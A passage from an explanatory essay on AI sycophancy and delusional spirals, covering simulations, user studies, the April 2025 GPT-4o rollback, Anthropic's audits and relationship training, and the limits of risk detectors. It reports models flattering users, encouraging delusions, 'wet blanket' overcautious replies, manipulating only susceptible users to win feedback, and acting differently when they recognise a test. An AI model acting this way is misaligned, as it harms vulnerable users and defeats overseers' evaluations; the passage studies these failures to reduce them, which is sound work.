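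It is hard to say where real assistants fall on this curve. Chandra and colleagues cite tests by Fanous and colleagues that put the sycophancy rate of leading models at roughly 50% to 70%. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that in the same tests, models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. The higher range would put assistants far above the 17% tipping point, and the lower figure would put them just below it. The simulation varies how often a reply supports the user's view regardless of the facts, and neither figure measures exactly that.

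### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Chandra and colleagues tested two remedies that developers might prefer to reducing sycophancy. One was to restrict the chatbot to true facts, though when sycophantic it still chose the fact that best supported the user. Spirals became less common, but at a sycophancy probability of 0.1 they were still significantly more common than at baseline.

This works because some true facts are misleading. With two facts to choose from, there is a 64% chance that at least one points the wrong way, so a truthful chatbot that always flatters can support a mistaken user in 64% of its replies, compared with 40% for an impartial one. The tipping point rises from about 17% sycophancy to about 42%. With ten facts, the chatbot would have something true but misleading to report more than 99% of the time. A real assistant that searches the web has far more than ten, so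 making it more accurate is not a substitute for making it less sycophantic.

The other remedy was to warn users. A warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often this one is sycophantic, and has to work that out while also trying to learn about vaccines. Warnings greatly reduced the spiral rate, keeping it below about 2% at every setting. But the risk was highest at middling levels of sycophancy. It was significantly above the baseline at probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5 and declined from 0.6 upwards, because users can quickly spot a chatbot that nearly always agrees and stop trusting it. A chatbot that flatters less often is harder to detect, and its honest replies give users a reason to keep listening.

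A partial cut in sycophancy, such as from 0.8 to 0.5, could therefore make things slightly worse for warned users. This is a weak argument against cutting, since the rates for warned users were so low and few real people reason this well. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. One, Eugene Torres, was an accountant who believed he was trapped in a false universe.

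Combining the remedies did not eliminate the problem. When warned users talked to a truthful but selective chatbot, spirals were rarer than among naive users, but they increased with sycophancy and were significantly above the baseline at sycophancy levels of 0.2 and higher. For warned users, the truthful chatbot was more dangerous than the one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a biased selection of true facts is harder to recognise than a series of fabrications.

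### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated rates aren't forecasts. Chandra and colleagues chose the starting belief, the strength of the evidence and the 99% threshold somewhat arbitrarily, and found that other choices changed the overall rates but not the pattern. Also, few people discuss a single claim with a chatbot for 100 rounds while using no other source.

The simulation also has no high-risk users. Everyone starts with the same belief and reasons perfectly, and nobody is ill, lonely or short of sleep, so it can't show whether a company should focus on particular people. Chandra and colleagues regard their simulated user as an upper limit on how well humans could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That limit holds for people who rely on the chatbot and reason less carefully, but someone who ignores the chatbot or asks a friend may be safer than a perfect reasoner with no other source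 of information.

The simulation also leaves out what real chatbots do besides supplying evidence. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues examined, chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against a user's belief, and their grand praise may have made users both surer of the belief and more concerned with it.

*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds connections between simulated users, so that each is influenced by their contacts as well as by a chatbot. A few well-connected users who learned the truth could lead the rest to abandon a shared false belief. The paper also describes an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more or less sycophantic depending on how satisfied the user is, which speeds up the spiral. With such a chatbot, a company might lower sycophancy at the start of a conversation only for it to rise later.

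#### A simulation with a threshold

An earlier model by the same group produced a different curve. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti multiply how strongly the assistant echoes the user by how much the user likes flattery. If the product is below a critical value, the user's scepticism pulls their belief back towards the middle. Above that value, the belief settles at either extreme and is hard to shift without strong outside evidence.

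Suppose the critical value is 1 and a company cuts the assistant's echoing from 1.0 to 0.8. For a user whose liking for flattery is 1.2, the product of echoing and liking falls from 1.2 to 0.96, which is enough to escape the trap. For a user whose liking is 2, it falls from 2 to 1.6, and the trap remains. That user would escape only if the company cut echoing by more than half.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted the model to data from real people. Still, the model shows how a population-wide change might prevent many cases without helping the people in the greatest danger. A company also can't learn the shape of the curve from theory alone, since two reasonable models of the same process give different results.

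### Experiments with people

Batista and Griffiths tested the basic mechanism on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot their current guess, and it showed them more examples. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both that guess and the real rule.

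| Examples the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Participants became more confident without getting closer to the truth, even though every example was accurate, as with Chandra's truthful but selective chatbot. The puzzle was abstract and took most people about five minutes, so the results are weak evidence about beliefs that matter to them. The experiment also compared kinds of feedback rather than amounts of sycophancy. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did too, comparing a sycophantic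 assistant with a neutral one and, in two of the studies, a challenging one.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to a dose-response study. They used instructions to make GPT-5.4-mini objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also tested its default behaviour. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up with the correct answer 82% of the time, the default 60%, the mild version 45% and the strong version 9%.

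Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They changed their opinions in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they used. They lost confidence in 14% of discussions with the objective version, 4% with the default, 7% with the mildly sycophantic version and 10% with the strongly sycophantic one. These rates didn't rise or fall steadily with sycophancy, and the overall difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance.

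The study provides no evidence that a small cut would change people's opinions, but it was too small and short to rule this out. It had only about 50 people per version, and discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges, while a delusional spiral can involve thousands.

### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

The most careful dose study so far lasted longer but varied a different behaviour, how strongly a chatbot acts as if it wants a relationship with the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, that corresponds to this behaviour. They added or subtracted different amounts of it to produce five versions of the model, from cold and formal (−1) through unchanged (0) to very warm and personal (+1).

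Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to warmer or colder versions of an AI assistant and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half discussed government policy. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones left people about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when the week's conversations ended. The warmer versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points, but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

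Attachment and the desire for future companionship peaked at the moderately warm setting of +0.5 and were lower at +1, where the chatbot's displays of feeling seem to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, below that peak, so a small cut in warmth should reduce attachment. The same cut from +1 could increase it.

This is only indirect evidence about sycophancy, because the researchers varied relationship-seeking behaviour, including humour, simulated emotion and claims to have lived experiences. As this behaviour increased, the model's sycophancy score on a standard test rose from 36.9% to 88.6%, though across a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of flattery from that of relationship-seeking.

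The length of exposure mattered as well as its strength. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had a single session, and the chatbot's warmth made no difference to their interest in AI companionship a month later. A company could therefore reduce exposure by discouraging very long use as well as by changing the replies.

Discussing personal matters instead of policy also raised people's reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of talking to a warmer version instead of a colder one (2.7 points). This supports targeting by situation, at least for dependence, since a safeguard for emotional conversations would apply where reliance grows fastest.

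### A worked comparison

None of these studies gives a curve for serious harm, but an invented example can show what a company would need to know. Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users. One per cent of them, or 10,000 people, have a 2% risk of serious harm in a year, and the rest have a 0.05% risk. The company can either lower everyone's risk by 20% or introduce a targeted measure that reaches half the high-risk group and prevents 80% of the harm among those it reaches. The last column shows the results if the high-risk group's risk is 10% rather than 2%.

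| | High-risk group has a 2% risk | High-risk group has a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the high-risk group | 200 | 1,000 |
| Cases among everyone else | 495 | 495 |
| Total cases | 695 | 1,495 |
| Prevented by a 20% cut for everyone | 139 | 299 |
| Prevented by the targeted measure | 80 | 400 |

In the 2% case, a high-risk user is 40 times as likely to be harmed as an ordinary user, but the population-wide cut still prevents more harm than the targeted measure. This is because most of the people harmed are among the 990,000 ordinary users, whom the targeted measure never reaches. In the 10% case, two-thirds of the harm falls on the high-risk group, so targeting prevents more harm even though it misses half of that group.

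As in the earlier calculation for high-risk programmes, the share of all harm that a targeted measure prevents is three numbers multiplied together. For a population-wide measure, it is simply the reduction in risk. The total harm is the same for both, so targeting prevents more when

**recall × effectiveness × high-risk group's share of harm > population-wide reduction in harm.**

In the 2% case, the high-risk strategy prevents 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.29, or about 12%, of the harm, less than the 20% the population-wide strategy prevents. In the 10% case, it prevents 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.67, or about 27%, more than the population-wide strategy. The two strategies prevent equal amounts of harm when the high-risk group suffers half of it. Because the group is so small, each member would then have to be about 99 times as likely to be harmed as an ordinary user.

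The rule also gives the share of the high-risk group that a detector must find. If the response is again 80% effective, the company would have to find more than 87% of the group to prevent more harm than the population-wide cut in the 2% case, but only 37% in the 10% case. The rule counts only the harm prevented, not the cost of either measure or the effects on people flagged by mistake.

A company could also do both, although the benefits would overlap. In the 2% case, the population-wide cut would leave 160 cases in the high-risk group, and the targeted measure would prevent 64 of them. Together, the two measures would prevent 203 cases, slightly fewer than the 219 from adding their separate results.

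#### How the curve changes the answer

The 20% in the example is a cut in harm, but a developer can directly control only the cut in sycophancy. The amount of harm prevented by making the assistant 20% less sycophantic depends on the dose-response curve, which can reverse both results.

In the 2% case, if the curve is a straight line but half the cases would have occurred even with a perfectly frank assistant, the cut would prevent only 10% of the harm. That is about 70 cases, fewer than the 80 the targeted measure would prevent. In the 10% case, if harm rises with the square of sycophancy, the cut would prevent 36% of the harm, or about 538 cases, compared with 400 for the targeted measure.

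The curve may also differ between groups. If the most susceptible users remained above their thresholds after the cut, as in the echo-trap example, they would not benefit. A 20% reduction among everyone else would prevent 99 cases, regardless of the high-risk group's risk. The targeted measure would prevent fewer cases (80) if that group's risk was 2%, but about four times as many (400) if it was 10%.

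## How far has sycophancy been reduced for all users?

Sycophancy in real assistants has changed by more than the 20% in that example, at least on their developers' own tests. The first change to draw wide attention was an increase.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's default instructions, which OpenAI says dealt with much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

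ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode. OpenAI changed the default for these users in two days, whereas Britain's food companies took eight years to lower salt intake by 15%. Population-wide changes can take effect much faster in AI than in food, whether they reduce harm or cause it.

The mistake came from training. OpenAI scores a model's answers during training on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users, and the weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.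 This was an early assessment, and it did not separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal from the effects of the other changes.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem because none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The new model did well on the tests OpenAI did run, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the trial users and launched. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to rate sycophantic replies more highly, so a trial that asks whether users like a model will tend to favour the more sycophantic one. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let bad behaviour block a release even when users like the model.

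The rollback removed the increase in sycophancy but not any that the earlier GPT-4o already had. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave over 25% fewer unsatisfactory replies in mental health emergencies. The 25% figure covers every kind of unsatisfactory reply in those emergencies, so it doesn't measure how much sycophancy fell.

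### Anthropic's audits of the Claude 4.5 models

Anthropic has published more detailed results from audits in which one Claude model plays a user in a worrying scenario, over dozens of exchanges with the model under test. Another model grades the transcript, and staff check some of the grades. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had scored 70% to 85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. They also did better than every other leading model Anthropic tested in November 2025 with Petri, a public version of the audit.

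If harm fell by around 70%, the population-wide strategy would easily beat the targeted measure in the earlier example. But the audit scores are relative, so they don't show how often real users get sycophantic replies. Anthropic had already considered Opus 4.1's sycophancy very low, so even a large percentage cut may prevent few cases.

The same models did much worse when a conversation had already gone wrong. Anthropic had them continue real conversations between users and older Claude models, as if the earlier replies were their own. Changing course is difficult in this test because models tend to stay consistent with earlier replies. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%.

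These figures may slightly understate the models' performance. Anthropic used a broad set of old conversations without selecting those in which Claude had behaved badly, so some may have contained little to correct. Even so, Anthropic sees a lot of room for improvement. It attributes the results to a trade-off between warmth and frankness. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and then reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

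Opus 4.5 recovered far better in a similar test on conversations about suicide and self-harm, responding appropriately 91% of the time. Anthropic has trained its models specifically to respond to the obvious danger in those conversations. There is no such signal when a user has received forty messages of praise for a business plan.

The recovery test also resembles what happens when a company replaces its model. Many users carry on with old chats, so the new model starts with the old one's flattery already in the conversation. The people with the longest and most involved chats may therefore benefit least from the upgrade.

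### Personal guidance and the relationship training

Anthropic's audits used invented scenarios, but its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined real conversations. The study started with a million conversations from March and April 2026, and keeping only unique users left about 639,000. About 38,000 of these (6%) were requests for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or what to do about a partner. An automatic grader then assessed whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

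Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Sometimes Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. It also helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

One in four is a high rate for a company whose models had done well in audits a few months earlier. The two studies used different graders and measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. But the ordinary conversations are better evidence of what users are exposed to, and they suggest that a model can score well in audits and still be frequently sycophantic on a sensitive subject.

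Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations. At a sycophancy rate of 25%, they would account for about a third of all sycophantic guidance conversations, more than any other topic. Anthropic therefore worked on relationships first, although spirituality had a higher rate. Rose used Down's syndrome to show that a large group at lower risk can produce more cases than a small group at higher risk, and the same applies to topics.

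#### Why relationships?

Anthropic found that users pushed back on Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% for other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't.

However, pushback can't explain much of the gap between topics. If it raises the sycophancy rate by 9 percentage points, and the share of conversations that include it is 6 points higher for relationships, the overall rate for relationships should be only about half a point higher. The actual difference was more than 15 points. Unless pushback has a much larger effect in relationship conversations than elsewhere, most of the difference must come from something else. The most likely cause is one-sided accounts, which Anthropic also mentions. Someone describing a quarrel can leave out whatever makes the other person's behaviour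 reasonable, and Claude has no way to check.

#### How Anthropic trained the new models

Anthropic's remedy is the clearest example so far of targeting by situation. The company studied how users push back in conversations that end in sycophancy, for example by criticising Claude's first assessment or giving large amounts of one-sided detail. It then built artificial conversations about relationships with the same features. The model in training wrote two replies to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each reply followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave.

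Unlike the training that went wrong at OpenAI, this method does not include users' approval in the grade, so a reply that would annoy the user can still score well. It depends on the grader's judgement, however, and a grader with the same blind spots as the model would pass them on.

To test the result, Anthropic again had its new models continue real conversations, this time ones where earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts to someone were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

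The halved rate applies to these deliberately difficult conversations, which users had chosen to share through the feedback button. It doesn't mean that the rate in everyday relationship conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many things change between models and it didn't train a version of Opus 4.7 without the relationship cases for comparison.

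Sycophancy also fell in other kinds of personal guidance. The training on relationship cases may have caused this, since a model that has learned to resist a one-sided story about a husband may also resist one about an employer. If so, targeted training can reduce sycophancy population-wide. This matters because halving sycophancy in relationship conversations alone would lower the overall rate in personal guidance only from 9% to 7.5%. But some unrelated change may instead have made Opus 4.7 franker about everything, with the relationship cases adding little. A developer could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with the relationship cases and one without.

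### Instructions and steering

A company can rewrite its default instructions much faster than it can retrain a model, as OpenAI did on that Sunday night. But it can make the default more sycophantic just as easily, since the objective and strongly sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini in Naveed and Fain's tests differed only in their instructions.

Other methods act on what happens inside the model. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) starts from the idea that a model's reply depends partly on what it assumes about the user. The researchers had models state these assumptions and compared them with the replies that followed. Different assumptions went with different kinds of sycophancy, and the researchers used these links to reduce it. Contrary to their expectations, they found more sycophancy when a model assumed that the user wanted an objective view.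 Users who ask for an honest opinion to avoid sycophancy may therefore get less protection than they expect.

Steering, which Kirk and colleagues used to make their chatbots warmer or colder, changes the model's internal activity directly. Steering that is always on can spoil answers that were already right. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a separate component, the gate, that checks each turn of the conversation and applies the correction only when needed, for example when a user's pressure might make the model abandon a correct answer. Across 15,900 test runs, which also covered invented medical information, the steered model resisted pressure about as well as models with more than 100 billion parameters.

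The gate leaves the model unmodified unless the user is arguing, which may last for only one message. This should reduce the risk of overshooting. But medical questions usually have a correct answer that the model can keep giving, unlike a question about whether to leave a marriage. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so a company that rents a model from another developer generally can't use it. Unlike a warning to users, though, steering and retraining don't rely on people noticing that an assistant is flattering them.

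### The newest models

Later Claude models seem to have improved further. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This is a mild case of the overshoot that weakens Rose's presumption of safety.

A new release may bring no progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes its mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies, but its chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment have no section headed sycophancy. A model could pass a test about crises and still take the user's side in every quarrel. It is not yet clear how Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released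 in November 2026, compare with earlier models on sycophancy.

A low audit score would also be less reassuring for these models than for older ones, because they more often recognise a test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In 43% of the transcripts from its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced something it did. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%.

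cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changes when this happens, or even in which direction. That is a fair complaint. The audits cover many behaviours besides sycophancy, so the 43% may not apply to the sycophancy scores in particular. But if a model is franker when it suspects a test, the audits will overstate how frank it is with users. Studies of ordinary conversations, like Anthropic's work on personal guidance, avoid this problem because the model has already replied before anyone decides to grade it.

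Exposure also depends on which assistant people use. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London invented a user with symptoms of psychosis and tested several chatbots with it. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model tried to calm things down. One company's improvement reaches only its own customers, not the whole population. Someone who dislikes a franker assistant can also switch to another company's, whereas British shoppers could not easily avoid the salt targets.

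### Long conversations and memory

Most tests of sycophancy use short conversations, but delusional spirals develop over long ones. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short, common exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent.

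Jared Moore, who led the study of 19 people's chat logs, has since helped build a test from similar records. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 conversation excerpts from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. The researchers gave each excerpt to a range of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models and graded the next reply. Every model showed less sycophancy, less delusional content and less help with causing harm than the original chatbots had.

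Some of this apparent progress is a selection effect. The researchers chose these conversations because something had gone wrong in them, and any model whose replies vary will look better on a second attempt at its worst replies. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and it also did much better when the researchers ran it again on the same conversations.

It is fairer to compare only models that were given the test. Among these, some of the dangerous behaviours were rarer in larger and more recent models, but others were not, and the larger model sometimes did worse. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help either. Moore and colleagues describe the remaining rates as high, especially given how many people use these systems.

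When GPT-5.4, a recent model, received more of the earlier conversation, its replies more often contained delusional content and less often discouraged violence. The content of the earlier messages did not fully explain this, so length itself seems to matter. The test covers windows of at most 20 messages, whereas conversations in the earlier chat logs averaged about 82 messages, and each participant had exchanged about 20,000 in total.

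Another limitation of the design is that the new model's replies don't affect what the user says next, because the test returns to the original transcript after each one. This could make new models look either better or worse than they are. A frank early reply might have ended the spiral, or a slightly sycophantic one might have encouraged the user to say something stranger, and the test would not capture either effect.

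*Lost in Delusion* (2026) suggests that small failures build up. Each time a model lets a delusional claim pass, it adds to what the researchers call "narrative debt", which makes later intervention harder. This would help explain why Anthropic's models so rarely corrected conversations that older versions had already led astray. It also implies that a population-wide reduction works best near the start of a conversation.

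Memory extends the problem from one conversation to the next. OpenAI has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the effects of sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a general increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found one when they gave models a profile of the user. *DelusionEval* leaves memory out and lists this as one possible reason why GPT-4o did better in its test than in the original chats, along with differences in default instructions and model version. If memory is part of the explanation, tests on accounts with no memory will underestimate the risk to regular users, about whom the assistant has stored the most information.

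### Can a better average hide a dangerous minority?

Average sycophancy can fall while some users get more of it. Suppose an assistant gives all its users sycophantic replies 20% of the time. After retraining, the rate is 5% for most people but 80% for the 2% who respond best to flattery. The average has dropped to 6.5%, a cut of about two-thirds, but the people most easily harmed get four times as much sycophancy as before.

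A 2024 experiment showed how training could produce this pattern. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users whenever that earned better feedback. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with everybody else.

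Manipulation earns approval from a susceptible user and disapproval from most others, so a model gets the most approval overall by telling them apart and manipulating only the susceptible ones. This can happen without any developer intending it. Further safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies helped in some of the experiments but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler.

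The users were simulated and the models are now old, so the experiment shows that targeting can emerge but not that it has emerged in a commercial assistant. OpenAI's 2025 update used a similar source of feedback, the thumbs-up button, but the company described a general shift in behaviour rather than one confined to a few people. Anthropic's relationship training removes the direct incentive, since users don't grade the replies. The experiment's main lesson for developers is that they can miss targeting if they measure only the average. In a random sample of 500 users, only about ten would belong to a susceptible 2%, so even severe mistreatment of them would barely change the result.

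The same reply can also affect people differently without any targeting. Saying that someone's feelings make sense is usually harmless, but it can be dangerous if the person is frightened of an imaginary conspiracy. *Lost in Delusion* measured how often replies that validated a user's emotions also confirmed a delusion or helped with something harmful. In delusional conversations, this happened in 73% to 81% of validating replies from open-source models and under 5% of those from the two proprietary models, so a model can comfort people without endorsing what they believe.

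*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda et al., 2026) compared susceptible and ordinary users directly, though again with simulations. The researchers took the Reddit histories of 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. A language model imitated each person, using five of their posts as examples, in a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5 or one of two small open models. For comparison, the researchers did the same with people from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. A classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 for language related to delusions.

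The scores rose over the conversation for the susceptible group and fell slightly for the other. The pattern was almost the same with all three assistants, so GPT-5 had no visible advantage over much smaller models, although OpenAI had presented it as less sycophantic than its predecessor. With GPT-5, scores rose about one and a half times as fast in the susceptible group as they fell in the other. The average over both groups would therefore rise only if more than about 38% of users were susceptible. At a realistic share, which is lower, a company that looked only at the average would conclude that talking to its assistant made people's thinking slightly healthier.

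There are good reasons to doubt that real people would follow these curves. A model imitating someone who writes about paranoia may write more and more about it whatever the assistant says, and the classifier may partly be measuring the topic. Shimgekar and colleagues call the conversations stress tests and make no clinical claims.

But changing the assistant's replies reversed the trend within the simulation. When the researchers reran the conversations and gave the assistant the score of each new user message, it stopped elaborating on strange beliefs and became more cautious. The susceptible group's scores then fell about as fast as everybody else's. This required only adding a number to the prompt, without retraining. With real users, its success would be limited by how well the classifier could distinguish people losing touch with reality from people writing fiction about it.

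## How accurately can an assistant identify users at risk?

The classifier in that simulation scored text, but a company following a high-risk strategy has to make decisions about people. "Identifying users at risk" can mean any of four tasks, and each needs a different kind of evidence that the detector was right.

| What the detector looks for | Example | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A risky message | A user writes that the neighbours control their thoughts | Trained readers agree about the message |
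| A risky conversation | User and assistant build up a conspiracy over 50 messages | Trained readers agree about the whole exchange |
| A person in crisis now | Someone is planning suicide tonight | A clinical assessment |
| A person who may be harmed later | Someone will develop a delusion next month | What happens to them |

A detector can do well at one task and badly at another. A novelist may write a message that looks psychotic in a conversation that is going well. Someone in crisis may ask only for train times, and someone who will be harmed next month may show no signs yet.

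### Labelling messages

Even judging whether a message is delusional is difficult, because people disagree about the right answer. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They counted a message as delusional if the writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible and was not joking, telling a story or speaking figuratively. Three people labelled a sample of messages. Their agreement was 0.53 for users' messages and 0.60 for the chatbots', measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

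A language model then labelled all 390,000 or so messages, and its labels were compared with the three people's most common answer. On users' messages, it had a recall of 80% and a precision of 67%, so a third of its flags were wrong. Recall and precision were slightly higher on the chatbots' messages, at 82% and 75%.

Delusions were common in these logs, so precision was higher than it would be elsewhere. The model flagged about 15% of users' messages. If a third of those flags were wrong across all the logs, about 5% of all users' messages were false alarms. OpenAI estimates that only 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the model would produce 80 correct flags and about 50,000 wrong ones per million ChatGPT messages. Ordinary conversations probably contain fewer borderline messages than these logs, but the false-alarm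 rate would have to be over 600 times lower for most flags to be correct.

Explicit danger is easier to recognise. When Moore and colleagues labelled logs from the same project, they set a strict threshold for suicidal and violent thoughts, then read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). Role-play was repeatedly hard to tell from sincere statements. The check couldn't measure how many messages the model had missed, such as those that used a euphemism for suicide. Moore and colleagues designed the tool to describe these users' logs, not to detect delusional conversations in general.

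### The base-rate problem

Shimgekar and colleagues trained their classifier on Reddit posts, half from forums about experiences such as paranoia and half from forums on subjects such as cooking. On posts held back for testing, its recall was 88% and its balanced accuracy was 93%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so specificity was about 98%.

If the classifier did equally well on ChatGPT users, only 3% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is 700 in a million. The classifier would find 616 of those 700, but it would also flag 2% of the other 999,300 users, or about 20,000 people.

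| Specificity | False flags per million users | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 94.4% | 56,000 | 1% |
| 98% | 20,000 | 3% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 38% |
| 99.94% | 600 | 51% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 86% |

Half the flags would be correct only if specificity reached about 99.94% with no loss of recall, which would require eliminating 97 of every 100 false alarms.

The table includes the first row because the published results are slightly inconsistent. Shimgekar and colleagues also report a precision of 94%. If half the test posts came from each kind of forum, as in the full collection, that precision implies a specificity of 94.4% rather than 98%. The classifier would then wrongly flag about 56,000 people per million, and its precision would be close to 1%.

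Real users would probably be harder to classify than the test posts. The classifier had to tell which kind of forum a post came from, and nobody had diagnosed the writers. Two people who labelled 100 of the posts agreed with the forum-based labels only 80% of the time. Some of the forums covered depersonalisation, a feeling of being detached from oneself, which people can have without believing anything false. The comparison posts were also easy to tell apart because they covered topics such as engineering, which people rarely discuss in a way that sounds paranoid. An assistant's users include novelists, people in unusual religious movements, and people with real stalkers, whose messages could be mistaken for delusions.

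Shimgekar and colleagues also compared the classifier's scores with human ratings of messages in their simulated conversations, and the two agreed 76% of the time. This test used a different rating scale, so the 76% can't be compared directly with the earlier 93%. It is still a reason not to assume that accuracy on forum posts will carry over to conversations, and especially not to judgments about people.

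Repeated screening makes false alarms accumulate. If the classifier wrongly flagged a random 2% of healthy users each week, about 65% of healthy users would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, some users would be wrongly flagged repeatedly, so the errors would affect fewer people. For example, the same horror writer might set off the classifier every week.

OpenAI compares identifying users at risk to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false positives to get useful recall. False positives also affect its estimate that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, because that estimate depends on automatic detection too. A detector with 99.93% specificity would flag 0.07% of users even if none had any such signs. OpenAI did not publish its detector's precision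 or recall with the estimate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 0.07% is error.

### Counting the cases a detector misses

A company can estimate precision by having people read the flagged conversations. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed cases are among all the conversations nobody flagged.

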